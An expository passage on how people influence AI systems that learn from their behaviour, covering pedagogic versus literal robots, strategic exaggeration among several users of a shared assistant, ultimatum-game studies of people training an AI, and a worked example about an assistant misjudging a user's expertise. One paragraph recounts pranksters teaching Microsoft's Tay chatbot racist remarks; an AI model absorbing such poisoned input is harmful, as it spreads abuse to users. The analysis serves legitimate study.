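Milli and Dragan prove that the second kind of mistake is never better than the first when both sides have the same payoff. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ for the literal and pedagogic robot, and U for their shared payoff. Then

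U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to a pedagogic person, so R₀ cannot do better with that person.
2. H₁ teaches the literal robot at least as well as H₀ does, by definition.
3. R₀ is the best response to a literal person, so R₁ cannot do better with that person.

The ranking does not settle which robot to build for a mixed population. If a share p of users teach, the literal robot is better when

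(1 − p) · [U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁)] > p · [U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀)]

Neither bracket is negative, but the ranking does not show which is larger. That depends on the task.

Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Each participant moved through a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colors was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. In one condition, participants played normally. In the other, they knew that a learner would see their route, and they received the learner's points as a bonus. These participants often crossed several safe colors or looped over safe tiles to show that they were harmless.

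The robot then had to infer the rules from the routes. As the theory predicts, a pedagogic robot did significantly worse with ordinary players than a literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with teachers, though not significantly. The pedagogic robot did better in simulations with people who followed the teaching model exactly.

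Real teachers evidently depart from the model. The teaching model described only 70 percent of the people in the teaching condition better than the literal model. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the result, because at 90 percent the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead of the literal one. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to departures from the model that nobody has identified.

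Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not help either. Milli and Dragan show why with an example of nine observations, in which two kinds of people choose among three actions. One model assigns the observed actions four times the probability that a second model does. But when the models are used to infer each person's kind from their action, the first assigns the right answers a joint probability of 0.125 and the second assigns them 0.148. So a company could get better at predicting what users will type but worse at inferring what they want.

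These results favor assistants that treat behavior as weak evidence and leave the teaching to users. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may be better if people find them easier to teach. But their participants had only seconds of practice with colored tiles, and someone who has used the same assistant for a year may teach more consistently.

### Several people teaching one machine

When a machine serves more than one person, they can end up competing to influence what it learns. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people and then acts to maximize the sum of their rewards. Each person cares about their own reward, so each may gain by exaggerating their preferences.

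In a widely used method, a robot matches the average of what people demonstrate. Suppose three colleagues share an assistant that learns the length of its answers this way. Two show it 200-word answers, and the third wants 300 words. If the third colleague honestly demonstrates a 300-word answer, the average will be about 233 words, but a 500-word answer will bring it to exactly 300.

If the other two respond in kind, the demonstrations move apart until someone reaches a limit. Here, the other two end up showing empty answers and the third shows 900 words, so the average is again 300. The third colleague wins only because the other two can't show answers with fewer than zero words.

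This incentive weakens as the number of users grows. If 999 of 1,000 users want 200 words, the remaining user would have to submit an answer of 100,200 words to get 300. The problem is therefore more serious for an assistant shared by a small team than for one trained on a whole population, unless many people act together.

The incentive also depends on what the others want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, simulated two people teaching a robot on a grid. The second person did best by acting naturally when the two had overlapping tastes, but did better by misleading the robot when the first wanted something quite different.

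No clever way of combining the demonstrations removes the problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which roughly states that people can manipulate any method of collective choice unless it gives one person control or allows only two outcomes. Their way around it is to have people teach through actions that matter to them anyway. A person then maximizes

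β · (reward from their own actions) + (expected reward from the robot's actions)

where β is the weight on the first part. Suppose each person makes a single choice and rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. Choosing a less-liked option costs at least β, and the robot's response can be worth at most M more. If β is greater than M, nobody chooses an option they like less. Fickinger and colleagues state the same bound for demonstrations of any length, but it should grow with the number of steps, because the robot's actions can then bring more than M in total.

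A smaller β still helps. Fickinger and colleagues consider a vote by three people among three options, with ties broken at random. They find that a third of all possible preferences allow manipulation when only the result counts, but only a ninth do when voters also receive the value of the option they vote for.

By this reasoning, a company should learn more honest preferences from requests people make for their own work than from a rating button, because a user loses nothing by giving a false rating. Fickinger and colleagues' real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversation. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. They had no use for its answers apart from the joke, so they lost nothing by teaching it badly. Tay also received an extreme number of such messages, a problem the proposal does not address.

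### What people do when they know they are training an AI

Experiments show that people change their behavior when told that an AI will learn from it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but people often reject offers below 30 percent.

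In the first experiment, participants responded to 24 proposals for dividing $10, half supposedly from an AI and half from other people, with offers ranging from $1 to $6. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told the 103 in the control group nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did (p = .01), but there was no clear difference for larger offers.

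Participants might reject low offers so that the AI makes them fairer offers in the later session. To test this, the second experiment added a group of 107 people who were told that only others would face the AI they trained. This group rejected low offers more often than the 101 people in the control group, and about as often as the 127 who expected to face the AI themselves. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people want the AI to be fair even when they gain nothing from it. They also mention reciprocity as a possible motive, since participants may have hoped that others would train a fair AI for them.

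Participants sacrificed little money by rejecting offers. They received 5 percent of the amount from one randomly drawn round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was drawn, or less than a cent on average. The training groups saw a webcam icon in every round to remind them that the AI was learning. Some may have reacted to feeling watched, and because the control group saw no icon, comparing the groups cannot rule this out.

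Participants also did not know how the AI would learn, so, like TikTok users, they had to guess. Turning down low offers is a sensible way to teach the AI only if it learns which offers people accept and does not ignore rejections.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report the same pattern across five studies in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers also invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI before kept playing differently. This supports the suggestion Cen and colleagues made after the music-player experiment that steering can become a habit.

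If the same holds for assistants, switching off memory may not immediately restore natural behavior. Someone who has spent months being careful about what they ask might keep doing so, and the company would then be wrong to assume that their behavior with memory off reflects their true preferences.

### Asking for a child's explanation

Suppose an oceanographer who usually asks an assistant technical questions wants it to explain the tides for their eight-year-old daughter. The oceanographer worries that the assistant will mistake them for a beginner and simplify its later answers.

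Whether the worry is justified depends on how the assistant interprets the request. Suppose it simplifies its answers once it considers the user more likely than not to be a beginner, and earlier chats have put that probability at 10 percent. Beginners ask for an explanation suited to a child in 10 percent of their requests and experts in 2 percent. One such request multiplies the odds that the user is a beginner by five, from 1:9 to 5:9, which is a probability of 36 percent, so the assistant doesn't simplify its answers. A second request raises the probability to 74 percent, and the assistant does simplify them, unless technical questions in between have lowered the odds.

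Suppose the oceanographer, who cannot see these numbers, thinks that one plain request has a 60 percent chance of making the next ten answers too simple. Each of those answers is worth 1 at the right level and 0.8 if it is too simple. The explanation for the child is also worth 1. Using an unrecorded chat, which the assistant neither saves nor remembers, lowers that value by 0.1, because the user has to switch modes and the assistant may not use what it already knows about them. Adding "this is for my eight-year-old" lowers it by 0.02 because of the extra effort, and leaves a 2 percent chance that the assistant misreads the request.

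| Choice | Explanation | Ten later answers | Total | What the assistant learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask plainly | 1.00 | 8.80 | 9.80 | Possibly that the user is a beginner |
| Avoid the question | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | Nothing |
| Use an unrecorded chat | 0.90 | 10.00 | 10.90 | Nothing |
| State the purpose | 0.98 | 9.96 | 10.94 | That the user has a child |

Avoiding the question is better than asking plainly if the feared chance is above 50 percent, but it is the worst of the three precautions. Here it only loses value, because a plain request would not have changed the later answers and would have given a total of 11. Stating the purpose is slightly better than the unrecorded chat, but only if the chance of a misreading is below 4 percent. Someone who would rather not tell the company about their child may prefer the unrecorded chat anyway.

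That choice protects the later answers only if the company keeps the chat out of everything the assistant consults. A promise not to train on the chat is separate. Since training on one conversation hardly affects the individual, the promise not to consult the chat matters more for protecting later answers, while the promise not to train on it matters more for privacy.

The oceanographer's caution can also affect other experts. Suppose most of them avoid the question or use unrecorded chats, so that plain requests for a child's explanation fall from 2 percent to 0.2 percent of what experts ask. If the company updates its estimates from the recorded chats, one plain request multiplies the odds that the user is a beginner by 50, raising the probability to 85 percent. The assistant then simplifies its answers after a single request, as the experts had feared. This is an externality like the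 one within groups of recommender users.

Experts who state their purpose also stop making plain requests, but they leave a record of what the statement means, so a new user can rely on it. The statement is credible because a beginner who falsely claimed to be asking for a child would later get answers that were too hard. Only someone who cared more about seeming knowledgeable than understanding the answers would have a reason to lie.

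### When saying it is enough

Users who can say what they want in plain language have no reason to distort their behavior, as long as the assistant acts on what they say and doesn't draw a contrary conclusion from what they do. The oceanographer's sentence works because it explains the request that might otherwise mislead the assistant, so the request is no longer evidence of the user's own level.

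A general instruction may be weaker. Suppose the oceanographer instead writes once, "I am an expert, so keep your answers technical," and the assistant takes this as evidence, multiplying its odds that the user is an expert by ten, from 9:1 to 90:1. Each later request for an explanation suited to a child still divides the odds by five, to 18, then 3.6, then 0.72. The assistant now simplifies after the third request instead of the second.

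The result changes if the assistant treats the instruction as a rule and ignores behavior when setting the level of its answers, much like a platform that promises to ignore some views. The user can then ask for any number of simple explanations without lowering the level of later answers. But a user who overestimates their knowledge will keep getting answers they cannot follow until they change the instruction, while an assistant that learns from behavior might have noticed their confusion.

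Users who can read and edit the assistant's notes can correct the errors they see there. But if the assistant also draws on past chats, it can reach the conclusion "beginner in oceanography" again after the user deletes that note. Users who know this still have a reason to be careful about what they ask, while others may believe that deleting the note solved the problem.

Statements and behavior can also conflict because people are inconsistent. A user may ask for brief answers and then spend longer on chatty ones. An assistant trained to maximize time spent would learn from the extra time, not the request. Shirali notes that the usual methods for training models to follow instructions assume there is no such conflict.

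The company's aims also limit what users can achieve by stating their preferences. In the cooperative game, the robot lacks only information about what the person wants, so telling it is enough. If a company profits from long conversations with its chatbot, as in Shirali's example, an engineer who asks for short replies would also have to refuse enough long ones to make short replies more profitable.
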